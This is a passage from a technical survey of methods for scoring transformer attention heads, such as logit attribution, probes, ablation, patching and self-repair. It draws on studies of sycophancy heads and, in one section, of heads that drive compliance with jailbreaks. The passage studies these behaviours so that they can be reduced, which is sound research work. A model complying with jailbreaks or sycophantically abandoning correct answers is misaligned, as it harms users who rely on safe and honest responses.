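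For a contrastive score, researchers compare the result between the two prompts in a pair. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses pairs in which a count is high in one prompt and low in the other. It projects each head's write onto the difference between two answer tokens' vectors, without applying the final scale, and ranks heads by how much the projection changes between the two prompts.

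The score depends heavily on the choice of answer tokens. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, point out that renaming the labels of a sentiment task from "positive" and "negative" to "favourable" and "unfavourable" leaves the task unchanged, but a head that raises the old labels' logits may not raise the new ones. They also want the score to compare the correct label with the wrong ones, as the logit difference does. They instead project what a head writes onto the space spanned by all the label vectors. The projection's length measures how strongly the head promotes labels in general, and a separate score measures how far it favours the correct one.

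The same difficulty arises with chat models, where a head that promotes "Absolutely" and "You're" may contribute substantially to sycophancy but score low on "Yes" minus "No".

### Projection onto a behaviour direction

A behaviour direction d comes from the residual stream itself, so it does not depend on a choice of answer tokens. The score is the length of Δw along it:

projection = Δw · d / ‖d‖

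Suppose a researcher computes d after layer 21, at the last prompt token. The stream at that point is the sum of the token embedding, which is the same on both sides, and the outputs of the heads and MLP blocks in layers up to 21. The projections of the heads and MLP blocks therefore add up exactly to the length of d, and dividing each projection by that length gives the component's share of the direction.

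This score can credit a head for a signal that does not yet relate to any output token. The result depends on the layer chosen for d, because heads in later layers have not contributed to it. The score is also partly circular because d is the sum of these writes, so a head with a very large Δw shifts d towards its own write and then scores well for being aligned with it.

### Write norm

The write norm is simply the length of Δw. Pandey used it to rank heads for sycophancy and for judging false statements:

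write norm = ‖W_O(head) × (mean z on side 1 − mean z on side 2)‖

Pandey calls this a form of direct logit attribution, but the formula contains no answer tokens or anything else specific to sycophancy. Only the choice of prompts links the score to that behaviour. The write norm also has no sign, so it does not show whether a head promotes agreement or opposes it.

A head's write norm sets an upper limit on its direct effect on the logit difference, because a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. A head with a very small write norm therefore cannot have moved the logit difference much directly. A large write norm shows only that the head's output differs between the prompts.

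### Linear probes

A linear probe tries to predict from a head's output which side of the contrast a prompt came from, or whether the model will give in. The usual choice is logistic regression, which fits a weight vector a and a constant b:

probability of sycophancy = σ(a · z + b)

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers train one probe per head and use its accuracy on held-out examples as the head's score. The probe's weight vector can then serve as a steering direction.

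Unlike the other scores, which depend on the signal's absolute size, a probe's accuracy depends on the signal's size relative to its variation from prompt to prompt. A tiny but perfectly consistent difference therefore gives perfect accuracy.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's residual stream has only three dimensions. The answer-difference vector u(Yes) − u(No), with γ already multiplied in, is (1, −1, 0), and the final normalisation divides by 2. Between the two prompts, head P's write changes by (2, 0, 0), head Q's by (0, 0, 3) and head R's by (0, 0.01, 0). If nothing else differs, the behaviour direction is the sum of these three changes, approximately (2, 0, 3).

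For the probe, we also need to know how much each head's output varies within one side of the contrast. Suppose this variation is normally distributed along the coordinate that changes, with standard deviations of 4 for P, 3 for Q and 0.001 for R.

| Score | Head P | Head Q | Head R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 1 logit | 0 | −0.005 logits |
| Projection onto the behaviour direction | 1.1 | 2.5 | about 0 |
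| Write norm | 2 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Best possible probe accuracy | 60% | 69% | nearly 100% |

Direct logit attribution ranks P first, with a score of (2, 0, 0) · (1, −1, 0) / 2 = 1 logit. Write norm and projection both rank Q first, although Q's write has no component along the answer-difference vector. The probe ranks R first, although R hardly affects the stream.

None of the four shows which head matters most. If a later layer reads the third coordinate and uses it to raise the logit for "Yes", the answer may depend more on Q than on P. If nothing reads it, Q's large write has no effect on the behaviour. Telling these cases apart requires an intervention.

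### Signals that later layers change

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, note that a direct projection onto an output vector leaves out the final normalisation and the effects of later layers. Later attention heads can amplify, cancel or reverse the effect of a head's write, and later MLP blocks transform the write nonlinearly. The effects of later layers matter more for early heads, which have more layers after them. Late heads therefore tend to score higher on direct logit attribution whether or not they are more important.

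Direct logit attribution would probably give a low rank to the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues identified in Llama-3.1-8B, even though patching them restores the correct answer. A head's output can represent "the option the user named" without pointing towards "B" or any other letter.

The tuned lens partly fixes this by training a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output from the residual stream at that layer. Gema and colleagues used such a map in place of the direct projection in Gemma-3-27B. Most high-scoring heads were still in the late layers, but the map also revealed two heads in layer 11 that the direct projection had ranked too low to notice. A linear map still cannot account for a signal that reaches its final form only inside an MLP block.

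Some researchers prefer direct logit attribution because it excludes indirect effects. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) examines prompts whose worked examples contradict each other. Patching a head that detects the conflict removes the conflict, so later heads have nothing left to resolve. The paper calls the detecting heads' high scores false positives. That label applies only if the aim is to identify the heads that resolve the conflict. A researcher looking for every head the answer depends on would want to include the detecting heads.

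The direct score can also select too many components. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that search for mathematical formulas, found that circuits chosen by direct logit attribution were larger than those chosen by patching. Both methods used the same thresholding procedure, a choice the paper calls arbitrary.

### Writes that later heads erase

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, by Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), describes a head whose high scores were almost entirely misleading. They studied GELU-4L, a four-layer model without instruction tuning. Head 2 in layer 0 writes a vector that stays in the residual stream until layer 2, where six of the eight heads write roughly its opposite and together remove about 90% of it.

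To test whether those six heads were responding to the early head, the researchers subtracted the early head's write from the input to the six heads' value vectors. About 91% of the write then survived layer 2's attention, compared with 12% in the normal run. In a separate sample of ordinary text, the early head's direct contribution and the erasing heads' contribution correlated at −0.70. For every logit the early head appeared to add, the erasing heads removed about 0.6.

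Janiak and colleagues then looked for tokens whose output vectors happened to align with the early head's write, and built prompts on which the model predicted those tokens. One prompt was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continued with "bottom". Under direct logit attribution, the early head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". When they fed the head unrelated text instead, its score stayed the same, so the head could not have been using the sentence to favour "bottom". The scores of other high-ranking heads changed sharply under the same test.

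Using a contrastive pair would have revealed this case. If a head writes the same thing whatever the prompt, its Δw is close to zero and so is every score based on it. But subtraction does not help when the erased write differs between the prompts. The writing head and the erasing heads then receive large scores with opposite signs, even though the signal never reaches the output. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and combining direct logit attribution with activation patching.

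### Heads that attention patterns missed

Scoring a head by what it writes can still work much better than scoring it by where it attends. Gema and colleagues studied how models find a fact in a long text when the question does not repeat the fact's wording. For example, a passage might say that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to Paris. The usual method for finding "retrieval heads" gives a head a higher score for attending to the token that the model then produces. This works when the answer is a copy of the attended token. In this example, however, a head could attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write something that promotes "Yuki", and the usual method would not count this toward the head's score.

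Logit-Contribution Scoring applies direct logit attribution separately to each position j that a head reads from:

φ(j) = A(j) × u(answer) · W_O(head) v(j)

A(j) is the attention weight, v(j) is the value vector, and u(answer) is the output vector of the correct token. The head's score is the sum of φ over the passage that contains the fact, minus the sum over the rest of the text scaled to the passage's length. This subtraction removes heads that promote the answer regardless of where they attend. The researchers average the result over the answer tokens that the model generates correctly.

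They tested six models, of which only Qwen3-8B has fewer than ten billion parameters. To disable a head, they replaced its query vector, which helps determine where the head attends, with an average one that didn't depend on the prompt. The table gives Qwen3-8B's score on 800 held-out questions after they disabled the top 50 of its 1,152 heads. ROUGE-L measures how much the generated answer overlaps with the correct one.

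| How the 50 heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Random heads | 0.358 or higher |
| Attended token matches output, literal retrieval task | 0.292 |
| Attended token matches output, non-literal task | 0.337 |
| Attention to the relevant passage minus attention elsewhere | 0.148 |
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.000 |

Much of the improvement comes from replacing token matching with a contrast between the relevant passage and the rest of the text, even when the score uses only attention weights. Including what the head writes then took the result to zero. This advantage was less consistent in the other models. It was clear in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B, roughly absent in two models, and reversed in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads chosen by attention alone reduced ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for heads chosen by Logit-Contribution Scoring.

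One objection to this kind of test is that disabling heads chosen because they raise the answer's logit is bound to lower that logit, whether or not the heads retrieve anything. To address this, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores. According to the paper, these heads also contribute heavily to the answer's logit, but mostly from text outside the relevant passage. ROUGE-L stayed close to its normal level, so a large contribution to the answer's logit was not enough to make a head necessary.

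### Probing and steering sycophancy heads

Genadi and colleagues compared what probes can detect with what steering can change. They trained probes to distinguish giving in from standing firm, using the residual stream and the MLP output at each layer, as well as single heads. In Gemma, the best MLP probe reached 97.3% accuracy, nearly matching the best residual-stream probe. Only a small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers, produced highly accurate probes.

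They then steered each kind of component by adding a multiple of the probe's weight vector during generation. They ranked all heads by probe accuracy, steered the top k together, and varied both k and the steering strength. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
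| Heads, probe directions | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Heads, random directions | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP output, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| MLP output, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the heads worked best in both models. The MLP probes separated the two groups almost perfectly, but steering along the probes' directions worked no better than steering along random ones. High probe accuracy therefore does not show that any later layer uses the information, or uses it along the probe's direction.

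The result for Llama is fairly strong, although random directions at the heads also reduced the rate, by 9 percentage points compared with 26.7. Gemma's result is weaker than it looks. The reported percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that was the test set, the rate fell from 35 of 86 initially correct answers to 31 of 90, which could easily be chance. Gemma's accuracy after the challenge rose by more, from 42.6% to 53.6%, but by the same calculation, over half of that gain came from questions it had first answered wrongly.

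The effect carried over unevenly to other tests. With the same kind of steering, Gemma's rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on the ARC science questions. Llama's fell from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU, about the same as with the system prompt, and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC.

Genadi and colleagues also compared the attention of Gemma's 32 most accurate heads with that of its 32 least accurate. The most accurate heads attended mainly to the later part of the conversation, including the user's doubt and the model's own apology, while the least accurate spread their attention more evenly. This pattern is consistent with the accurate heads passing on the user's disagreement, but also with the probes merely detecting an apology the model has already begun to write.

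The experiment lacks a comparison that tests the ranking itself, because the random baseline changes the direction without testing other heads. Steering a set of heads with mediocre probes, each along its own probe direction, would show whether high probe accuracy identifies the heads that matter or whether steering many heads at once is enough.

### How well the scores predict interventions

Pandey tested the write norm against activation patching, one head at a time, in three models of up to eight billion parameters. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.53 to 0.61 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.41 to 0.47 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.56 to 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each range covers sycophancy and judging false statements.

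Pandey overstates how well the two measures agree by saying that patching reproduces the write-norm ranking. A correlation of 0.41 to 0.61 means write norm accounts for 17% to 37% of the variation in patching scores. Part of the mismatch may be noise, since the tests on Gemma and Qwen used only 30 pairs, but Llama's correlation was no higher with 150. Write norm is reasonable for a first screening of heads, but it doesn't track patching scores closely enough to identify the ones that matter.

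Noise in the write norm is unlikely to explain why it is only moderately related to what happens when someone intervenes on a head. When Pandey replaced the TriviaQA questions with ones from the Natural Questions dataset, the write norms of Gemma-2-2B's heads for sycophancy had a correlation of 0.99 with the originals, and the top 15 heads were the same.

Gema and colleagues made a similar comparison for Logit-Contribution Scoring. In Qwen3-8B, two of its ten highest-scoring heads were also in the top ten from single-head patching. In Gemma-3-12B, three were. Two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average, so the methods agree more than by chance, but most of their top heads differ. In Gemma, several of the heads found only by Logit-Contribution Scoring were in layer 0. Later layers may cancel what these heads write, as in GELU-4L. Alternatively, other heads may do the same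 work in parallel, so that changing one head has little effect even though the group matters. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and the second would be a weakness of single-head patching. Gema and colleagues treat their top heads as collectively important, without claiming that each one is.

Projection onto a behaviour direction did worst in a comparison in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026). The paper studied whether a model follows a passage that contradicts a fact it has memorised. The behaviour direction for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was the mean residual stream on questions where the model followed the passage, minus the mean on questions where it relied on memory, and was used at layer 21 of 28. Adding this direction to the residual stream did affect the model's answers, which matched the passage 56.9% of the time,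 compared with 46.0% for random directions of the same length.

But the behaviour depended on different heads from the ones that wrote most strongly along the direction. Gupta and Gupta disabled each head in turn and picked out the eight whose removal had the largest effect on the logit difference. In four models, none of these eight were among the heads selected by projection. The heads that projection selected also varied with the layer at which they read the direction. Projection favoured heads in layers 19 to 21 when they read it at layer 21, and heads in layers 10 to 15 when they read it at layer 15.

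Gupta and Gupta tested the initial interpretation, that early heads determine the outcome and late heads write it into the stream, by removing each set and measuring how much of the signal along the direction disappeared. Removing the heads selected by projection reduced the signal by 0.174, while removing 100 random sets of eight heads reduced it by 0.141 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.108. The difference was well within chance (p = 0.36), even though the measure should have favoured heads chosen for writing along that direction. Removing the heads found by disabling one at a time reduced the signal by 0.638, more than removing any of the random sets did.

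One plausible explanation is that many components write along the direction, so removing any eight makes little difference, whereas a few earlier heads determine what all of them write. Seven of the eight necessary heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B are in layers 2 to 15. The eighth is in layer 27, so no projection onto a direction read at layer 21 could have found it.

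## Removing or replacing one head at a time

Researchers test whether the rest of the model uses a head's output by changing that output partway through a run, letting the later layers run on the changed value, and comparing the model's answer with its usual one. The result depends on the replacement value. In the table, "clean" is the prompt that produces the behaviour and "corrupted" is its contrastive partner.

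| Intervention | What replaces the head's output | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | What happens if the head adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a set of reference prompts | How much depends on what the head writes for this prompt in particular? |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another prompt, drawn at random | Would the head's output on some other prompt do as well? |
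| Patching, corrupted into clean | Its output on the corrupted prompt | Does the behaviour need this head's signal? |
| Patching, clean into corrupted | Its output on the clean prompt | Can this head's signal restore the behaviour? |
| Path patching | Its output on the partner prompt, along one route only | Which later component does the effect pass through? |

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

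All three kinds of ablation follow the same steps. The researcher runs the prompt up to the head's layer, overwrites the head's z vector at the last token or at every token, and lets the run continue. Overwriting z only at the last token misses any effect the head has through earlier tokens.

Zeroing a head's output is the easiest method because it needs no second prompt. But a head may write a large vector that hardly changes from prompt to prompt, and the later layers were trained with that vector present. Removing it can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. The behaviour may then break because the vector is missing, even if the head carries no information about the behaviour.

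Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a scale for how far an ablation goes. Let a be a component's activation on the prompt, a′ its activation on the contrastive partner, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with a value v is then a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged. A dose of 0 puts it at the midpoint between its values on the two prompts, where it no longer separates them, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value. Suppose the activation is 10 on a true statement and 8 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of 2(9 − 0)/(8 − 10) = −9, far beyond the normal value for a false statement. On the false statement, zero is a dose of +9, which exaggerates the component's signal that the statement is false. Zeroing this component therefore pushes the model towards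 "False" on both prompts instead of removing the signal.

Mean ablation lands near the midpoint on average if the reference set is balanced, though not for every pair. The choice of reference prompts also determines what the ablation removes. If every reference prompt contains a wrong opinion from the user, the average keeps whatever the head writes when such an opinion is present. Replacing the head's output with that average would make the head look unimportant for sycophancy, even if it carries the relevant signal.

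Resampling always inserts a vector that the head really produces, but that vector can introduce a competing answer. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) faced this problem in *Copying Before Suppression*, a study of early training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of base models. These checkpoints tend to complete sentences like Zhang and Nanda's, about John and Mary, with the repeated name, "John", instead of "Mary". If they had replaced a head's output with its output on another prompt, the error might have shrunk only because the replacement introduced a third name as a possible answer.

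Each head's replacement output was its average over prompts in which the two relevant positions held different names, in both orders. These prompts shared no names or sentence templates with the test prompts. Replacing the outputs of a preselected set of heads with these averages raised the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one by 0.18 to 0.80 in four models. The heads had therefore been contributing to the error, and no single substitute name could explain the improvement.

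### Patching in both directions

Activation patching works like resample ablation, except that the inserted output comes from a chosen partner prompt instead of a random one. Copying the head's corrupted output into the clean run tests whether the behaviour survives without the head's usual signal (necessity). Copying its clean output into the corrupted run tests whether that signal alone restores the behaviour (sufficiency).

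Whether a head counts as necessary or sufficient depends on the pair of prompts. A head that passes the sufficiency test still relies on everything the two prompts share, including the question and the chat template, and on all the later layers that turn its signal into an answer. A stricter test also switches off all the other heads, as Pandey did with Phi-4.

A large patching effect can also come from disruption alone. Dahiya and Blondin patched the residual stream at the second "John" in an early Pythia-160M checkpoint, replacing it with the stream from a sentence that had a different name there. This raised the logit difference by 0.95. Random vectors of the same length as the original stream raised it by 0.92. Almost all of the effect came from losing the original contents, so the patch gave no evidence about what the inserted vector contained. The same control would work for a single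 head.

### When either head is enough

Suppose heads A and B each write 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If at least one of them writes 1, a later MLP pushes the output towards "Yes" and the logit difference is +4. Otherwise, the logit difference is −2.

Removing A from the clean run leaves B writing 1, so the logit difference stays at +4 and A scores 0. Removing B alone gives the same result. In the corrupted run, inserting A's clean output alone raises the logit difference from −2 to +4, a recovery of 1, and inserting only B's does the same. A researcher who only removed heads would discard both, and one who only inserted clean outputs would give each head full credit for the behaviour.

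The scores swap if the MLP responds only when both heads write 1. If it adds the two signals, each head scores one half on both tests.

| What the MLP needs | Share lost by removing one head | Share recovered by inserting one head |
|---|---|---|
| Either head | 0 | 1 |
| Both heads | 1 | 0 |
| The sum of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two heads' scores add up to 1 only in the last case, so a recovery of 0.3 does not generally mean that a head contributes 30% of the effect. In this example, running both tests on every head distinguishes the three arrangements, and removing the heads together confirms that the model needs at least one of them.

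Something similar happens in vision-language models when an image contradicts common knowledge. According to *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), removing 21 heads of Qwen-VL 7B together changed some of its answers, but in 85.5% of those cases, removing any one of the heads alone did not change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the effect of removing the group.

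The study's count of changed answers makes the heads look more interchangeable than they are. Removing a single head still lowered the logit margin of the answer from memory by 0.2 to 1.7, so each head contributed something. This pattern fits heads whose contributions add together better than heads that duplicate one another.

### Path patching

Activation patching shows how much a head matters in total, but the effect may travel through any number of later components. Path patching isolates one route. Wang and colleagues used it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), their study of how GPT-2 small chooses between the two names. To test the route from a sending head S to a later head R, a researcher takes three steps:

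1. Run both prompts and store every head's output.
2. Rerun the clean prompt with S's output from the corrupted run, holding all the other heads at their clean outputs. Record the input that reaches R.
3. Rerun the clean prompt with R's input replaced by the recorded one. Let everything after R respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

The researcher can also replace the input to R's query, key or value alone. Changing the query or the key shows whether S affects where R attends, and changing the value shows whether S affects what R copies. With grouped-query attention, a changed key or value also reaches the other heads that share it.

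To measure a head's effect on the output instead of on another head, the researcher needs only the second step and reads the logits directly. *HydraHead* (2026), which scores heads to design models that mix attention types, measures direct effects this way. It holds all later attention outputs at their clean values but recomputes the MLPs, so the result includes the head's effect through later MLPs, which direct logit attribution leaves out.

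Path patching holds the other heads' activations fixed so that they can't react to the change, which creates a combination of activations that no prompt would produce. A path-patching score describes one route in isolation and does not predict the effect of removing the head. The method suits questions about order, such as whether the opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B act through the later answer-retrieval heads.

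Qwen2.5-1.5B has 54,432 pairs of heads in different layers, each a possible route from the earlier head to the later one, so researchers usually start from a few heads that already look important and work backwards.

### Self-repair

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed GPT-2 small's three name-mover heads, and the logit difference between the names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues had named backup name movers, made up for most of the loss. Their direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues also prevented the eight from changing their outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

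Self-repair occurs when later parts of a model compensate for a component that has been removed. McGrath and colleagues observed this after removing one attention layer from Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model, and called it the Hydra effect in a 2023 paper of that name. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading token. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to the final normalisation and part to small sets of MLP neurons. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

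Self-repair can hide the importance of both the head that a researcher removes and the heads that replace it. Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores could pick out the eight backups among the remaining heads, measured by the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone in the intact model gave 0.60. Ranking them by how much that effect increased when the name movers were also removed gave 0.94.

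The method needs a set of primary heads to start from, and the evidence for it is weaker outside this example. The ranking agreed with the measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the selected heads accounted for the model's response to a removal better than random heads did, but they beat the model's next-strongest heads of the same type in only five.

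#### The final normalisation

Some repair occurs even when no other component changes its output. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, so removing a head's output usually makes the divisor smaller, which makes the remaining contributions larger.

Suppose a residual stream has a component of 4 towards the correct answer, of which one head supplies 3, and a component of 3 at right angles to it. Its length is 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives an answer component of 0.8. Without the head, the components are 1 and 3, the length is about 3.16, and the scaled answer component is 0.32. Dividing by the original length of 5 would have given 0.2. The head's direct contribution was 0.6, but removing it lowers the scaled answer component by only 0.48, because dividing by the shorter length offsets about a fifth of the loss.

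This cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues repeated their measurements with all normalisation divisors fixed at their usual values, the backups kept about 80% of the increase in their effects, and the score for identifying them rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

#### Components that push back

MLPs can appear to compensate for a removed head when they have only stopped counteracting it. For example, a head might add 4 to the logit difference and cause a later MLP neuron to subtract 2, for a net contribution of 2. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit difference falls by 2 instead of 4. A researcher who compares this drop with the head's direct effect will conclude that something made up for half the loss, though no component has taken over the head's function.

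Ahmad and colleagues found this arrangement in four instruction-tuned models of seven to nine billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They changed these neurons' activations in steps, using the dose scale, and measured how the contributions of 81 later units changed. These units were single neurons and directions within the weights, which are smaller than whole heads.

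For 68 of the 81, the contribution changed roughly in proportion to the dose:

contribution = constant + γλ

Of these, 52 had a negative γ. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights because they offset part of the main neurons' signal, and the offset shrinks as the signal does. Straight lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 across models. A backup that stayed inactive until the signal disappeared would have produced a bend. The base versions of the models responded the same way, so instruction tuning did not create the effect.

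Ahmad and colleagues argue that ablation releases opposition that was already present. Their figures do not measure how common counterweights are, because they chose units whose output vectors promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie". Their evidence for whole heads comes from GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight-line pattern, and all seven were counterweights. A head that writes more of the answer as the name movers write less is still a backup in the ordinary sense, but the finding that it responds gradually is new.

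Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases they checked. One reason may be that they swapped activations between prompts, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deletion does. The amount of compensation a study reports therefore depends partly on the type of ablation it uses.

#### How much a removal can hide

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the sources of repair in GPT-2 XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters. The study zeroed increasing numbers of the heads that supply the answer, and the logit difference fell by less than the sum of their direct contributions. Three terms explained the gap to within 0.001 logits: a weaker effect from heads that suppress copied words, the net change in all the other heads and MLPs, and the final normalisation.

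The amount of compensation varies widely between models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from each of several base models and measured how much they lost of the benefit of seeing the same random text twice. The loss ranged from 3.6% in GPT-2-large to 63.7% in the most affected model. A low score in a removal test is therefore weak evidence that a head plays no part, particularly when no one has tested it as part of a group.

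### Router heads in an introspection task

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) patched every head of three instruction-tuned models, one at a time, to learn how a model can report a change to its own internal state. The prompt lists ten labelled words. In some runs, the researchers add a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one of the words, without changing the text. The model has to give the label of that word, or answer "none" if it detects no change.

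The models named the right position in 44% to 66% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was only 0% to 7%, so the models were not simply responding to any large disturbance. But Zou and colleagues first screened the models' vocabularies and kept the 300 concepts that worked best, so these rates do not apply to concepts in general.

The researchers took one head at a time, replaced its output at the last prompt token with its output from the run without an added vector, and measured how far accuracy fell. Replacing most of the heads this way barely changed accuracy. In each model, the largest drops came from one or two heads in a single layer, which the researchers call router heads.

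The next experiment tested what the router heads do by adding the vector at one word and forcing these heads to attend to the token just after a different word, where no vector had been added. All percentages in the table are averages over digit, letter and number-word labels, both in order and shuffled.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the model | 1,152 | 1,024 | 768 |
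| Router heads | Layer 24, heads 29 and 31 | Layer 17, head 24 | Layer 29, heads 1 and 11 |
| Normal accuracy | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| After redirection: names the word the heads attend to | 63% | 70% | 36% |
| After redirection: names the word with the vector | 2% | 4% | 28% |
| After redirection: answers "none" | 33% | 18% | 31% |

In Qwen and Llama, the answer mostly followed the router heads' attention. The effect was much weaker in Gemma, where other heads probably also carry some of the position information. The models gave the label of an unaltered word, which suggests that router heads pass on the label of whichever word they attend to.

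The role of Llama's router head may not be specific to introspection. The head is in layer 17, and Chen and colleagues found that the same model begins to retrieve multiple-choice answers at about that layer. It could be a general head for fetching labels that the introspection task also uses. Patching it on ordinary multiple-choice questions would show whether it is.

The router heads affect the answer but are far from sufficient to produce it. Zou and colleagues copied their outputs from a run with an added vector into a run without one. The share of answers naming any position changed little, from 11% to 14% in Qwen, 37% to 43% in Llama and 12% to 10% in Gemma. Whether the model names a position depends more on a separate group of 32 "gate heads" in earlier layers, which the researchers selected jointly with a learned mask. Copying the gate heads' outputs into a run without the vector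 raised the share to 42% in Qwen, 69% in Llama and 63% in Gemma.

The single-head sweep counted a wrong "none" as an error, so it could have detected the gate heads, but they did not stand out. Learned sets of gate heads did clearly better than random sets from the same layers only once the sets reached a size somewhere between 16 and 32 heads. Patching one head at a time is good at finding bottlenecks like the router heads, but it can miss a function that many heads share.

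The sweep also covered only the last token. The router heads attend to the token after the altered word, so an earlier head probably moved the signal forward one position. Finding that head would require another sweep that patches that token.

### Screening heads before removing them

A full sweep is much slower when the behaviour being studied is free text, because the model has to write its replies again after each removal. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that make models comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past the model's refusals. They found that the wrappers drew about as much attention in runs that ended in compliance as in runs that ended in refusal, although they had expected compliance to depend on how strongly the request's tokens attend to the wrapper.

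They then tried three quick measures for choosing which heads to remove: the change in the size of a head's output, the variance of its output, and its largest changes at individual tokens. Removing the heads chosen by each measure reduced compliance on new prompts below the 74% baseline. The change in output size, which is the simplest of the three and resembles the write norm, worked best.

The ablation sweep in the paper's main results covered only heads that had already passed one of the screens, although the paper describes the experiment as a comparison with a direct ablation sweep. The results show that screening followed by ablation can find heads that affect compliance, but they cannot show how many important heads the screening rejected.

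Gautam and colleagues also tested gentler interventions on the selected heads. Multiplying a head's output by 0.5, 1.5 or 2, or shifting its attention, had weak and inconsistent effects. Compliance fell much more when they removed the output completely. They conclude that partial scaling is a poor substitute for ablation.

The difference may come partly from how they measured compliance. A reply either complies or refuses, so halving a head's output could move the logits half as far as removing it without changing any reply. Measuring the logit difference would have shown whether the effect was proportional, as it was for most of the units that Ahmad and colleagues tested. Zeroing may also work better because it takes the model outside its normal range. Behaviour on harmless prompts stayed close to normal, which is evidence against general damage, although a judge can mistake broken text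 for a refusal.

### The cost of testing every head

For each pair of prompts, a full sweep of Qwen2.5-1.5B takes two runs to store the normal outputs and 336 runs with a different head replaced in each. For 100 pairs, the total is 33,800 runs, or 67,400 if the researcher patches in both directions.

A run takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. With 100-token prompts, the sweep in one direction takes about 10¹⁶ operations. A graphics card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish it in under two minutes, though real code is usually slower.

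The computation required grows with both the number of heads and the number of parameters. Llama-3.1-70B has 15 times as many heads as Qwen2.5-1.5B and about 47 times as many parameters, so the same sweep takes around 700 times as much computation, or 20 hours at the same speed. Llama's weights alone occupy 140 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter, too much for one 96 GB card. If the model also writes a 200-token reply in each run, the computation roughly triples, and the time grows by more because the model generates tokens one after another.

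If a patch affects only the last prompt token, researchers can reduce the computation by storing the keys and values for earlier positions, which don't change, and recomputing only the final position. For a 100-token prompt, this removes up to 99% of the work and makes single-token tests of a 70B model practical. Storing keys and values this way does not help with ablations at every token.

*HydraHead* describes another way to reduce computation, which is to patch whole layers first and then test single heads only in the layers that matter. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, testing all 28 layers and then the 60 heads in five selected layers would take 88 patched runs per pair instead of 336. However, two heads with opposite effects can cancel each other within a layer, and the researcher would then discard both without testing either individually. Gradient estimates avoid the layer step by scoring all the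 heads from a single backward pass, but they only approximate what patching would measure.

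## Scoring all heads at once with gradients and learned gates

Testing every head at one token takes minutes in a small model, but testing every head at every token takes far longer. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so a 100-token prompt needs 102,400 patched runs per pair. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2022, estimates all these results from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training.

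### A first-order estimate of patching

Let L be the logit difference in the target run, seen as a function of one head's output z at one token, and let z′ be the head's output in the source run. If L were a linear function of z, the effect of patching would be exactly

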